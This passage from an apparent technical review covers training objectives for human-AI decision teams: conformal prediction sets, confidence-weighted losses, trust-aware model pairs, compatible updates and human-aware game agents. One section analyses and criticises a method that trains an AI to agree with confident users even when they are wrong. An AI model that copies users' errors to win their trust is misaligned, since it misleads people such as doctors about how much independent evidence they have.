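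In general, the worst-case total loss from learning over $T$ decisions grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{|\mathcal H|\,|\mathcal B|\,T}$, where $|\mathcal H|$ and $|\mathcal B|$ are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps this loss to order $\sqrt{|\mathcal H|\,T\log T}$, which doesn't depend on the number of AI confidence levels. On data from the card game and the earlier tasks, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could learn with smaller losses even when alignment was imperfect, as long as a weaker form of alignment held. Because the learner was an algorithm, these tests don't show how quickly people would learn.

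### When the AI changes people's confidence in themselves

Both approaches depend on what the person's own confidence means. The fitted display assumes that people will respond as they did in the training data, and multicalibration assumes that "70% sure" will still mean what it did when the developer collected the data.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that working with an AI can change people's confidence in their own judgement. They asked 270 people to predict incomes in three stages of 40 tasks each, first alone, then with an AI that stated its confidence, then alone again. People's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence in the second stage, and the shift persisted in the third. Researchers had already seen the same convergence between people who make decisions together.

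When people's confidence changes but their ability doesn't, their calibration changes too. Suppose someone is right on 60% of the cases where they say they are 60% sure. After working with a very confident AI, they start saying 75% on the same cases. A system that still interprets 75% as it did before will overestimate how much the person knows, and the adjusted confidence it displays will be wrong. Exaggerated advice could make this worse, because people might become surer without becoming more accurate, and then resist the next correction.

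The shift was smaller when people learned after each task whether they had been right. Li and colleagues also varied whether the AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or a decision-maker under human supervision. Their results suggest that a developer who fits a display to people's confidence should measure it in people who already use the AI, and refit the display as they gain experience. Real-time feedback would also help, but in medicine the outcome may not be known for months.

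### Offering a short list of answers

A developer can also show people a set of possible answers instead of a confidence level they would have to interpret. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system in which the expert must choose an answer from the set, so the expert never has to judge when to trust the model.

The sets come from conformal prediction, which works with any trained classifier. The developer takes some extra cases with known answers, called a calibration set, and gives each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true answer. To build sets that contain the true answer about 90% of the time, a developer with 120 such cases uses the 109th smallest score as a cut-off. This percentage is called the coverage. For a new case, each possible answer is scored in the same way,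 and the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8 and the classifier gives 50% to cat, 30% to dog and 15% to bear, their scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85, so the set contains cat and dog.

High coverage is not the same as helping people. A set that contains every possible answer has perfect coverage and is no help at all. When the person must choose from the set, their accuracy is the coverage multiplied by how often they pick the right answer when it is there. In these constructed figures, the middle option is best:

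| Coverage | Person's accuracy when the true answer is in the set | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 79.2% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 85% | 94% | 79.9% |

The developer can therefore choose the coverage that maximizes the person's success rate. The classifier is still trained with log-loss, and the team's objective is used only to set this one number. The developer can do this by trying different cut-offs with real people, which requires no gradient and so avoids the flat regions that Bansal and colleagues struggled with.

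The first system chose the cut-off using a simplified model of the expert, and its evidence came from simulations. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) replaced that model with the assumption that a person who picks the right answer from one set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it.

Under this assumption, each response also reveals what would have happened under many other cut-offs. A calibration set of 120 cases allows 120 cut-offs, and an ordinary search would need a separate response for each one. With the assumption, each response settles at least half of the remaining cut-offs, so about seven responses settle them all. No experiment can check the assumption directly, because nobody can answer the same question afresh with two different sets. But people were more accurate on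 average with smaller sets, except on very easy images.

The study behind these results collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants. People sorted images into 16 categories, such as animals, vehicles and household objects. They were 76.0% accurate alone, and the classifier was 84.8% accurate. The new search found a better cut-off than the earlier method, which relied on a simplified model of the expert.

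The researchers also compared two versions of the system. The strict version required people to choose from the set, while the lenient one let them pick "Other" and give a different answer. People were more accurate with the strict version at every reasonable cut-off. If coverage is 95%, answering from outside the set can help in only 5% of cases and can do harm in the other 95%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) reports that people using the lenient version gave a right answer from outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. Some of those wrong answers may have come from within the set.

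Under the strict version, even an expert who knows the true answer can't give it if the set omits it. This does no harm when people are sorting images, but a doctor would have to record a diagnosis they believed was false. The participants were online workers, and the researchers call for studies with experts such as doctors. People who know more about the task may benefit more from being able to choose an answer outside the set.

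### Sets that leave out the likeliest answer

Conformal sets of this kind always consist of the classifier's top answer, its top two, and so on. De Toni and colleagues show that the set that helps the person most may be quite different. In their example, three answers have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The person never confuses the second with the third, but chooses the first 40% of the time when either of the others is true. When the first is true, they guess.

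| Answers offered | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|
| First only | 40% |
| First and second | 41% |
| All three | 49% |
| Second and third | 60% |

Leaving out the most likely answer is best, because the person can then always tell the other two apart. The calculation assumes that when the system removes an option, the person chooses among the rest in the same relative proportions as before.

The example also shows a problem with using accuracy as the objective. If the first answer were a dangerous disease, no patient like this who had it would be diagnosed correctly with the most accurate set. Before using such sets in medicine, a developer would need to penalize some mistakes more than others, as in team utility.

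De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly when there are many possible answers. Guaranteeing even a rough approximation is also hard. They instead propose a greedy algorithm, which adds one answer at a time, always the one that most improves the person's estimated accuracy. The algorithm does this first with only the top answer available, then with the top two, and so on, and keeps the best set it finds. The developer needs to know only how often the person, working alone, mistakes each answer for each of the others.

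By the same estimate of accuracy, the algorithm's sets are never worse than conformal sets, and in simulations they came close to the best sets. However, the algorithm would not find the set that gives 60% accuracy in the paper's example. The accuracy of a one-answer set is the probability of that answer, so the algorithm always adds the most likely answer first and never removes it. In the example, it would offer all three answers, which gives 49% accuracy. It can improve on conformal sets by skipping lower-ranked answers, but not by leaving out the top one.

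Other researchers let people use sets as they like. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence that people can use them effectively. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) objects that the best way to use such a set is not well defined. A decision maker can use calibrated probabilities to weigh the options, but a set with 90% coverage doesn't show how likely each answer in it is, so two people with the same goals could reasonably use the same set differently. This matters less under the strict design, because the person only has to choose the answer in the set that seems most likely to them.

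*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead has the person and the AI build the set together. The method aims to use what each knows without making the person's own set worse. The resulting sets outperformed those of the person or the AI alone across several kinds of task. This result concerns the quality of the sets, and someone still has to choose an answer from them.

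## Losses that account for trust and for what users expect

The expected-utility objective assumes a rational person who compares the model's stated confidence with a threshold. Real people also consider how sure they are of their own answer and how the AI has behaved before. A developer can build both influences into the training loss. But when people rely on the AI based on past experience, its behaviour on one case affects whether they follow its advice on another, so a mistake on an easy case can lead them to reject good advice on a hard one.

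### Weighting cases by the person's confidence

Mahmood and colleagues model the first influence but not the second. As explained earlier, they assume that confident people ignore the AI, and they give each training case a weight of $1-F(C_i)$, the chance that someone with confidence $C_i$ in their own answer follows its advice. That weight comes from the team's expected loss on case $i$:

$$F(C_i)\,\ell(h_i,y_i)+\big(1-F(C_i)\big)\,\ell(m_i,y_i)$$

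Here $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the person's and the model's answers. Training can't change the person's own loss, so the developer minimises only the second term. If everyone ignored the AI above exactly 75% confidence, the weight would be 1 for cases below that level and 0 for the rest.

Because these weights don't depend on the right answer, they leave the ideal probabilities unchanged wherever the weight is above zero. Like team utility, they can help only when the model can't learn everything, because its capacity is low or training stops early.

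The weights use people's confidence instead of their accuracy because confident people ignore advice even when they are wrong. In simulations, confidence weights led to better team decisions than accuracy weights, especially when people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The gain over an ordinary model was largest when that model was good at the same cases as people.

Mahmood and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment on WoofNette, a set of images of five easily recognised objects and five dog breeds. In a pilot, 206 people classified images from a sample of 500. The researchers used how much people agreed on each image as a stand-in for confidence, and trained a network to predict that agreement for other images. They then trained one image classifier with ordinary log-loss and another with the weight $1-C_i$. Each of 130 people classified 18 images with advice from one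 of the two classifiers.

| Images | People alone (pilot) | Ordinary model | Weighted model | Team with ordinary model | Team with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dog breeds | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted model was less accurate overall, but the people it advised were more accurate. Most of their gain came from the dogs. On objects, the weighted model was 23 points less accurate than the ordinary one, yet its poor advice didn't lower the team's accuracy. (The paper's table marks the rise from 82% to 86% as highly significant, while its text calls the rise insignificant, which is more plausible for about 1,100 answers.)

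The team with the weighted model also narrowly beat the ordinary model working alone. However, the researchers had stopped training both models at about 65% accuracy, close to human level, because a fully trained network would have left people little to add. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can improve a team by choosing which cases a limited model learns, but it doesn't show that the weighted model would beat the best model available for the task.

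The assumption that confident people ignore the AI is only roughly right. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted from short texts whether a company's share price would rise or fall, then saw an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed, people switched to its answer 23% of the time if their confidence was above the median and 42% of the time otherwise. Confident people switched 30% of the time when the AI's stated accuracy was 80%, but 16% of the time when it was 51%, so their beliefs about the AI mattered too.

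A developer may also struggle to estimate the weights. In the same study, simple models were about 67% accurate at predicting whether a person's confidence was above or below the median, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When trust depends on agreement

Amin and colleagues keep the rule that confident people follow themselves, but make reliance on the other cases depend on trust. They cite earlier experiments suggesting that people lose trust in an AI mainly when it contradicts them on cases where they feel sure. Let $\mathcal D_a$ be the cases where the person is confident and $\mathcal D_c$ the rest. If the model disagrees with the person on a share $d$ of the cases in $\mathcal D_a$, the person follows its advice in $\mathcal D_c$ with probability $1-d$. The team loss is

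$$L_{\text{team}}=L(\mathcal D_a,h)+L(\mathcal D_c,m)+\big[L(\mathcal D_c,h)-L(\mathcal D_c,m)\big]\,d$$

where $h$ marks the person's losses and $m$ the model's. Training can't change $L(\mathcal D_a,h)$, the loss from the person's own confident decisions. The last term is the cost of distrust, which is the extra loss from the person's own answers in $\mathcal D_c$ multiplied by how often they fall back on them.

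Suppose people are wrong on 40% of the cases where they need help. A model that is wrong on only 10% of those cases, but contradicts confident people half the time, gives a team error there of

$$0.10+(0.40-0.10)\times0.5=0.25$$

A second model is wrong on 20% of cases but contradicts confident people only 10% of the time. The team's error with this model is $0.20+(0.40-0.20)\times0.1=0.22$. The model's advice is worse, but the team does better with it because people follow it 90% of the time instead of 50%.

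The more accurate the model is compared with the person, the more distrust raises the team's error. Each ten-point cut in disagreement lowers team error by three points with the 10%-error model and by two points with the 20%-error model.

If the model is worse than the person on the cases where the person is unsure, the formula rewards disagreement on the cases where the person is confident. For example, if the person's error on the unsure cases is 10% and the model's is 30%, team error is 30% when the two always agree on the confident cases and 10% when they never do. Training could then lower the loss by making the model disagree with people so often on the confident cases that they stop following its advice. A developer would do better to withhold the advice than to train the model this way.

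Accuracy alone produces only limited trust under this model. Suppose confident people are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A perfectly accurate AI contradicts them on 10% of cases. An AI that errs on 10% of cases, independently of their errors, contradicts them on $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=18\%$. If confident people were right half the time, both AIs would contradict them on half the cases, and greater accuracy would not increase trust.

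### Why one model has to compromise

Training one model on this loss means pursuing two goals. The model should agree with people where they are confident, which Amin and colleagues call alignment, and be right where they are unsure, which they call complementarity. Their main theorem concerns how much complementarity the model gives up for each small gain in alignment. If $L_a$ and $L_c$ are the two losses and $\theta$ the model's parameters, a small step that lowers $L_a$ as steeply as possible raises $L_c$, per unit of improvement in $L_a$, by

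$$\mathcal T(\theta)=-\frac{\nabla L_c(\theta)^\top\nabla L_a(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_a(\theta)\|^2}$$

They prove that this sacrifice grows without limit as the model approaches the best aligned model, if the two goals remain sufficiently opposed.

A model with one parameter shows why. Let the alignment loss be $L_a=\theta^2$ and the complementarity loss be $L_c=(\theta-1)^2$, so the best aligned model has $\theta=0$ and the best complementary model has $\theta=1$. Between these values, a small change in $\theta$ lowers one loss and raises the other, and $L_c$ changes by $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as much as $L_a$.

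| $\theta$ | Alignment loss | Complementarity loss | Price of a small gain in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 99 |

Near $\theta=0$, the remaining gains in alignment are tiny, while complementarity is still getting worse at nearly its full rate. The same happens with any two smooth losses that have different minima and trade off against each other. The theorem therefore shows that complete alignment is a bad target for a single model, but it doesn't show that the best compromise is a poor one.

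Amin and colleagues also bound the benefit of using two models. If a share $p$ of cases falls in the confident region, the best single model's loss exceeds that of two specialists by at least

$$\frac{\kappa\,\mu\,p(1-p)\,D^2}{2}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the specialists' parameters, $\mu$ measures how sharply the losses curve, and $\kappa=2\alpha-1$, where $\alpha$ is people's accuracy when they are confident. In the one-parameter example with $p=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$, two specialists have a loss of zero. The best single model, at $\theta=0.5$, has an average loss of 0.25, and the bound is also 0.25. This result holds for a weighted sum of the two losses. The real team loss multiplies them and is not convex, so Amin and colleagues claim only that the bound is indicative in that case.

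The conflict depends on capacity and information. A single network could copy people on one kind of case and be right on the other if it could tell the two apart and had enough capacity to learn both. In the paper's simulated college admissions, test scores matter more for one group of applicants and grades for the other. The single model received only test scores and grades, while the two-model system also received each applicant's group and used it to pick the right specialist, so part of its advantage came from better information. As the bound predicts, the gains grew as the specialists diverged and peaked when the groups were equal in size.

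### Two specialists and a routing rule

The proposed remedy is to train a complementary model and an aligned model separately and show the person advice from one of them. The developer trains the complementary model on the right answers and gives more weight to cases where people are unsure, as Mahmood and colleagues do. The developer trains the aligned model on people's own answers and gives more weight to cases where they are confident. An ordinary loss such as log-loss suits both, though for the aligned model it no longer measures whether the prediction is true.

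Ideally, the system would show the aligned model's advice exactly when the person is confident. But it usually can't observe that, so Amin and colleagues use what they call the Rational Routing Shortcut:

$$\text{show the aligned model's advice if } \mathcal C^a(x)\ge\mathcal C^c(x)$$

where $\mathcal C^a$ and $\mathcal C^c$ are the two models' confidence levels. They prove that team accuracy is then at most $\varepsilon$ below what it would be with perfect knowledge of the person's confidence.

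The proof relies on strong conditions. The aligned model must be more confident than the complementary model on every case where the person is confident, which amounts to assuming that the rule routes those cases correctly. On other cases where the aligned model is more confident, its probability of being right must be at most $\varepsilon$ lower than the complementary model's.

The second condition could easily fail because the two confidence levels measure different things. $\mathcal C^a$ is the chance that the aligned model has predicted the person's answer, and $\mathcal C^c$ is the chance that the complementary model is right. Suppose the aligned model is 70% sure that people will call a dingo a Rhodesian Ridgeback, and the complementary model is 60% sure that it is a dingo. The rule shows "Ridgeback", repeating the person's likely mistake on a case where they may need help.

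### Results on WoofNette

Amin and colleagues tested the method on the images from the earlier experiment. The behaviour-aware model in the table is a single network trained on the team loss. Simulated people were 65.1% accurate on their own.

| Advice from | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
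| Behaviour-aware model | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, routed by the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, routed by the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two-model team beat the team with the ordinary model by 6.0 percentage points and the behaviour-aware team by 4.2. (The paper's headline gains of 9% and 6% are relative increases.)

But the two-model system is also far more accurate on its own. It scores 82.6% alone, 7.5 points higher than when it is teamed with the simulated people, so they made its answers worse overall. Amin and colleagues had stopped training the individual models near human accuracy, and combining two specialists recovered much of the accuracy lost by stopping early. The table includes no ordinary model trained to 82.6% and no pair of ordinary models, so we can't use it to separate the benefit of trust from the benefit of accuracy.

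A rough calculation suggests that accuracy could explain the whole gain. It assumes an ordinary model that is right on 82.6% of both objects and dogs, and people who are right on 86% of objects and 46% of dogs, as in the pilot. It also assumes that people are confident about every object and unsure about every dog, and that their errors are independent of the model's. They then agree with the model on about 71% of objects and so follow it on 71% of dogs. Their accuracy on dogs is $0.71\times0.826+0.29\times0.46=0.72$, and team accuracy over both kinds of image is 79%. The same method gives 72% for the ordinary model in the earlier experiment, compared with 69% in this simulation, so it probably overstates the result by a few points. Even so, the team would do about as well as with the two specialists.

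People also rarely mistake one object for another, such as a parachute for a golf ball, so matching their answers is nearly the same as being correct. WoofNette is therefore a weak test of whether agreement itself helps.

The comparison between the behaviour-aware and ordinary models is fairer, because each is a single network. With the behaviour-aware model, team accuracy was 1.8 points higher, although the model's own accuracy was 4.9 points lower. If people behave as the simulation assumes, this comparison is the better evidence that the training objective matters.

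The simulation used the same trust rule that was used to design the method, and the earlier live experiment gives some reason to doubt that rule. Mahmood and colleagues' weighted model contradicted people on objects far more often than the ordinary model did, so by the trust rule people should have followed it on about 54% of dogs, compared with 74% for the ordinary model. If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, the accuracies in that experiment imply rates of 72% for the weighted model and 60% for the ordinary one. These estimates are rough because the figures for people alone come from different images, and 18 images may be too few for distrust to build up. But the gain from a complementary model was seven points with real people, compared with 0.8 in the simulation.

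### Agreeing with people who are wrong

A model rewarded for agreeing with confident people will learn to repeat their mistakes, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of alignment risks reinforcing poor human judgement. They justify it by arguing that confident people would have ignored a correction anyway, so agreeing with them does no harm in those cases and makes people more willing to accept help in others.

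Takayanagi and colleagues' finding that confident people accept some corrections weakens this defence. Suppose confident and unsure cases are equally common, and compare a model that is always right on the confident cases with one that copies people there. Both models are wrong on 10% of the unsure cases, where people alone are wrong on 40%. If confident people are wrong 10% of the time, the first model disagrees with them on 10% of the confident cases. The resulting distrust raises the team's error on unsure cases from 10% to 13%. The first model makes up for this if people accept at least 30% of its corrections. In the share-price study, confident people accepted 23%, which is below that level, but they accepted 30% when the AI's stated accuracy was 80%.

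So in some plausible settings, the copying model gives fewer total errors, but some errors may be more serious than others. A doctor who is confidently wrong about a dangerous disease may need a second opinion more than one who is unsure and already plans another test.

Agreement can also mislead people about how much evidence they have. If a doctor and an independent adviser are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, then when they agree they are right $0.64/(0.64+0.04)=94\%$ of the time. If the adviser has learned to repeat the doctor's answer, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree. A doctor who doesn't know the adviser is repeating them may skip a test that would have revealed a mistake.

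Telling users would avoid the deception but probably also remove the benefit, since people have little reason to trust an adviser they know is copying them. The method is hard to justify in medicine or law if it works only while users misunderstand what the agreement means. In the simulations, the purely aligned model also made decisions worse. The team was 60.7% accurate with it, which is lower than people alone, because agreement on easy cases led people to trust the model too much on hard ones.

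A more honest way to avoid needless contradictions is to penalise the model only when it contradicts people who are right. This would discourage obvious errors on easy cases without rewarding the model for copying people's mistakes. None of the models in the WoofNette simulation works this way, but researchers had already proposed a similar penalty for a different problem, in which a new model contradicts its older version.

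### Updates that break what users have learned

People who use a model for months learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal gives the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate model to predict which patients will return to hospital, and has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate model that makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she starts accepting wrong advice.

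The 2019 study that Bansal reprints in the dissertation measures this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but all ten errors per hundred cases are new to the user. Of the 80 cases the old model got right, the new model gets 70 right, so compatibility is 87.5%.

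The effect on the team can be much larger than one would expect from that number. For example, a user might have learned exactly which 20 cases to check, with the same payoffs as before: 1 for accepting right advice, −1 for accepting wrong advice and 0.5 for solving a case unaided.

| | Total payoff per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Old model | 90 |
| New model, user keeps old habits | 70 |
| New model, user has learned its errors | 95 |
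| Update with no new errors, user keeps old habits | 90 |

After the incompatible update, the user accepts all ten new errors and still checks 20 cases that no longer need checking. The team loses 20 points per hundred cases until the user adapts, and then gains five per hundred. For every hundred cases handled with the old habits, the team needs 400 cases after the user adapts to recover the loss.

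To discourage new errors, Bansal and co-authors add a penalty to log-loss:

$$L_c=\ell(h_2(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathbb 1[h_1(x)=y]\,\ell(h_2(x),y)$$

The second term, which they call dissonance, applies only where the old model $h_1$ was right. With $\lambda=1$, it doubles the loss in those cases. If the new model $h_2$ gives the true answer a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 where the old model was wrong and 1.02 where it was right. The developer chooses $\lambda$ to trade accuracy against compatibility.

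This looks like another weighted log-loss, but the weight now depends on the right answer, which can distort the probabilities. Suppose that, on a group of similar yes-or-no cases, the old model's answer is right 40% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the expected loss for giving that answer probability $q$ is

$$-0.8\ln q-0.6\ln(1-q)$$

and its minimum is at $q=0.8/1.4=0.57$. The new model therefore keeps the old answer, with 57% confidence, although the other answer is right more often. This does avoid some new errors, but a person reading the confidence would be misled. The distortion disappears when the inputs determine the answer, because the old model is then either always right or always wrong on such a group.

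The researchers also tried penalising the new model for departing from the old model's probabilities, either on all cases or only where the old model was right. Neither penalty worked as well as penalising new errors. The old model was trained on less data, so a new model that matched its probabilities also copied its poor confidence estimates.

### Testing compatible updates

The 2019 study tested the effect on people with a game. Players judged whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a right recommendation earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also let the game compute the answer and earn nothing. They could not learn the task itself, only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. In related tests, players scored lower when Marvin's errors were more random or the objects had more visible features.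 Players who described its errors correctly scored highest.

After 75 of 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Scores rose when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it introduced some, players scored lower than the researchers estimated they would have without the update, extrapolating from an earlier experiment.

The payoffs made new errors especially costly. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 after it. Accepting one unexpected error cost 16 cents, which would take at least 80 rounds to recover through the update, and only 75 remained. The experiment shows that a more accurate model can make a team worse, but an incompatible update could still increase earnings if mistakes were cheaper or the model were used for longer.

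Bansal and co-authors then measured compatibility on real datasets. They trained an old model on 200 cases and a new one on 5,000, both with ordinary log-loss, and compared their performance using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model | Dataset | AUC, old | AUC, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
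| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Recidivism | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The new models ranked cases better but got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old models had got right. The lowest compatibility score, 0.40, was for the mortality model and calls for some caution. If the old mortality model had been right on 70% of cases, the new one could have been right on at most 58%. The update may have improved the ranking of patients without giving more right yes-or-no answers, in which case a better cut-off might have restored some compatibility.

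Training with the penalty made the updates more compatible. Moderate improvements in compatibility generally lowered AUC only slightly, while very high compatibility could lower it more. Developers can compare several trained models before choosing $\lambda$, but they still need to know how much a new error harms their users, which this test did not measure.

### Updating language models

Later work usually counts negative flips, the cases that an old model gets right and a new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases:

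$$\text{NFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y_i^{\text{new}}\ne y_i,\;\hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\big]$$

Compatibility is 1 minus the ratio of the negative flip rate to the old model's accuracy. For the update from 80% to 90% accuracy, the negative flip rate is 10%, so compatibility is $1-0.10/0.80=87.5\%$, as before.

*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in updates within several families of language models, with the highest rate above 60%. The rate depends heavily on how researchers score the task. Summaries produced many flips because their scores are continuous, so even a small change can count as a flip. Flips were also more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. A developer who compares only average scores can therefore see a small improvement and miss many changed answers.

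*MUSCLE* proposes a compatibility adapter, a trained add-on that reduces negative flips while mostly keeping the new model's gains. In one multiple-choice test of an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter lowered the negative flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1%.

It would also help to warn users which answers an update is likely to have made worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in six updates of open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain these new errors, and it explained them less well on harder tasks. The best predictor varied with the task. Users who check only the kinds of question where the old model was unsure would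 therefore miss some of the new errors.

Some negative flips also harm a team more than others. In the 2019 study, an update is locally compatible if it introduces no errors on the cases where a particular user trusts the AI. A new error does little harm if the user always checks that kind of case, but it becomes the final decision if they always accept the AI's answer. A developer could therefore weight the penalty for each new error by the probability that users accept that kind of answer. This would require a record of which answers users accept and which they check, which test questions with right answers don't provide.

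## Objectives for assistants that work with a person over many steps

An AI that gives a single recommendation is done once the person accepts or rejects it. Helping someone cook a meal or write an essay takes many steps, and the value of each step depends on what the person does next. A chess move that is best for an expert may leave a beginner in a position they don't know how to play, and a polished reply may be based on a wrong guess about what the user wanted. Log-loss on the next move or word doesn't account for either problem. To train for the final result, a developer needs a model of the person that predicts a series of responses, which is harder than predicting whether someone will accept one piece of advice.

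### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Games make the problem easy to measure because they have a score. Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this works better for playing against people than with them. In their competitive example, the agent chooses a move that would earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent chooses a move that would earn the team 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

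They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 points. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchen layouts. They used log-loss to fit a network that predicts a player's next action, then trained a new agent with this network as its partner. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to increase a reward, here the team's score. The method therefore uses log-loss only for the human model and trains the assistant on the team's result.

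Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agent and an agent trained with a population of other AI agents, and both differences were statistically significant. It scored highest in three layouts and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. In one layout, self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited there while the person filled the bottom one.

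The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated person could not do. Simulations with a human model that never adapts can therefore overstate the benefit of training with such a model.

The benefit might also come from variety, since a partner that imitates people is less predictable than a copy of the agent. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because the agent trained with a population had similar trouble with people. But *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports better results from an agent trained on deliberately different conventions, or ways of dividing the work. In one layout, it was the only one of four agents to score above 3.25, the average with an expert human partner. The evidence is thin, since the test had only 25 users and a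 p-value of 0.045.

Training partners also need to vary in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied population of AI partners added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had been trying to maximise the game's score, so none had a preference like this.

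### Chess engines for weaker partners

A strong partner may need to choose a worse move if a weaker player has to play the next one. Suppose one move gives a team an 80% chance of winning if an expert plays the team's next move, but only 40% if a beginner does. Another gives 70% with the expert and 60% with the beginner. An ordinary engine would choose the first. If a coin toss decides who plays next, the team has a 60% chance of winning with the first move and 65% with the second.

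*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied two chess games in which a strong partner and a weak one play as a team. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays. In hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with it. The weak partner in both games was a version of Maia, an engine that imitates human players. It was trained on games by players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

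They built three strong partners. The first searches ahead using only Maia's predictions. The second considers who might play the next two turns, or which move Maia would choose with each type of piece, and picks the option with the best average result. The third is Leela, a superhuman engine, retrained on games between mixed teams. Each partner teamed up with Maia to play against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the share of games won, counting a draw as half a win.

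| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with Maia's predictions | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Short look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% or 4.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The retrained engine has two figures because it has a version for each game. For hand and brain, another table in the paper gives 55% for the look-ahead engine and 56% for the retrained one. All three engines lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess but were better partners for Maia than Leela was. Maia did poorly in their place, so being weaker than Leela was not enough to make an engine a good partner.

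In the tag-team games, each move by the look-ahead engine reduced its team's chance of winning by 0.21 percentage points more than each move by Leela did. But each move by the engine's weak partner reduced that chance by 0.84 points less than each move by Leela's weak partner. Part of this 0.84-point gap came from traps the engine set for the opposing weak player. A version of the engine that only set traps won 62.5% of its games, while one that only tried to help its partner won 57.0%. A doctor's assistant has no weak opponent to trap, so the 57.0% is the better guide to what adapting to a partner can achieve.

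No people played in these experiments, and the engines had an exact model of how their partner was likely to move. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with models of 23 individual players, the look-ahead engine still used a generic Maia to predict their moves, and its median result fell to 53.3%. With a weak partner of about the same strength but a very different style, it won only 44.0%. The team would have done better with Leela, so a sufficiently inaccurate human model can be worse than none.

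### Scores and ratings

People's opinion of an AI teammate could also serve as the training objective. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for measures that predict this opinion. In the study, 241 people played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and may give only a few hints. Each person played four games with each of two AI agents and rated both as teammates.

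| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with copies of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
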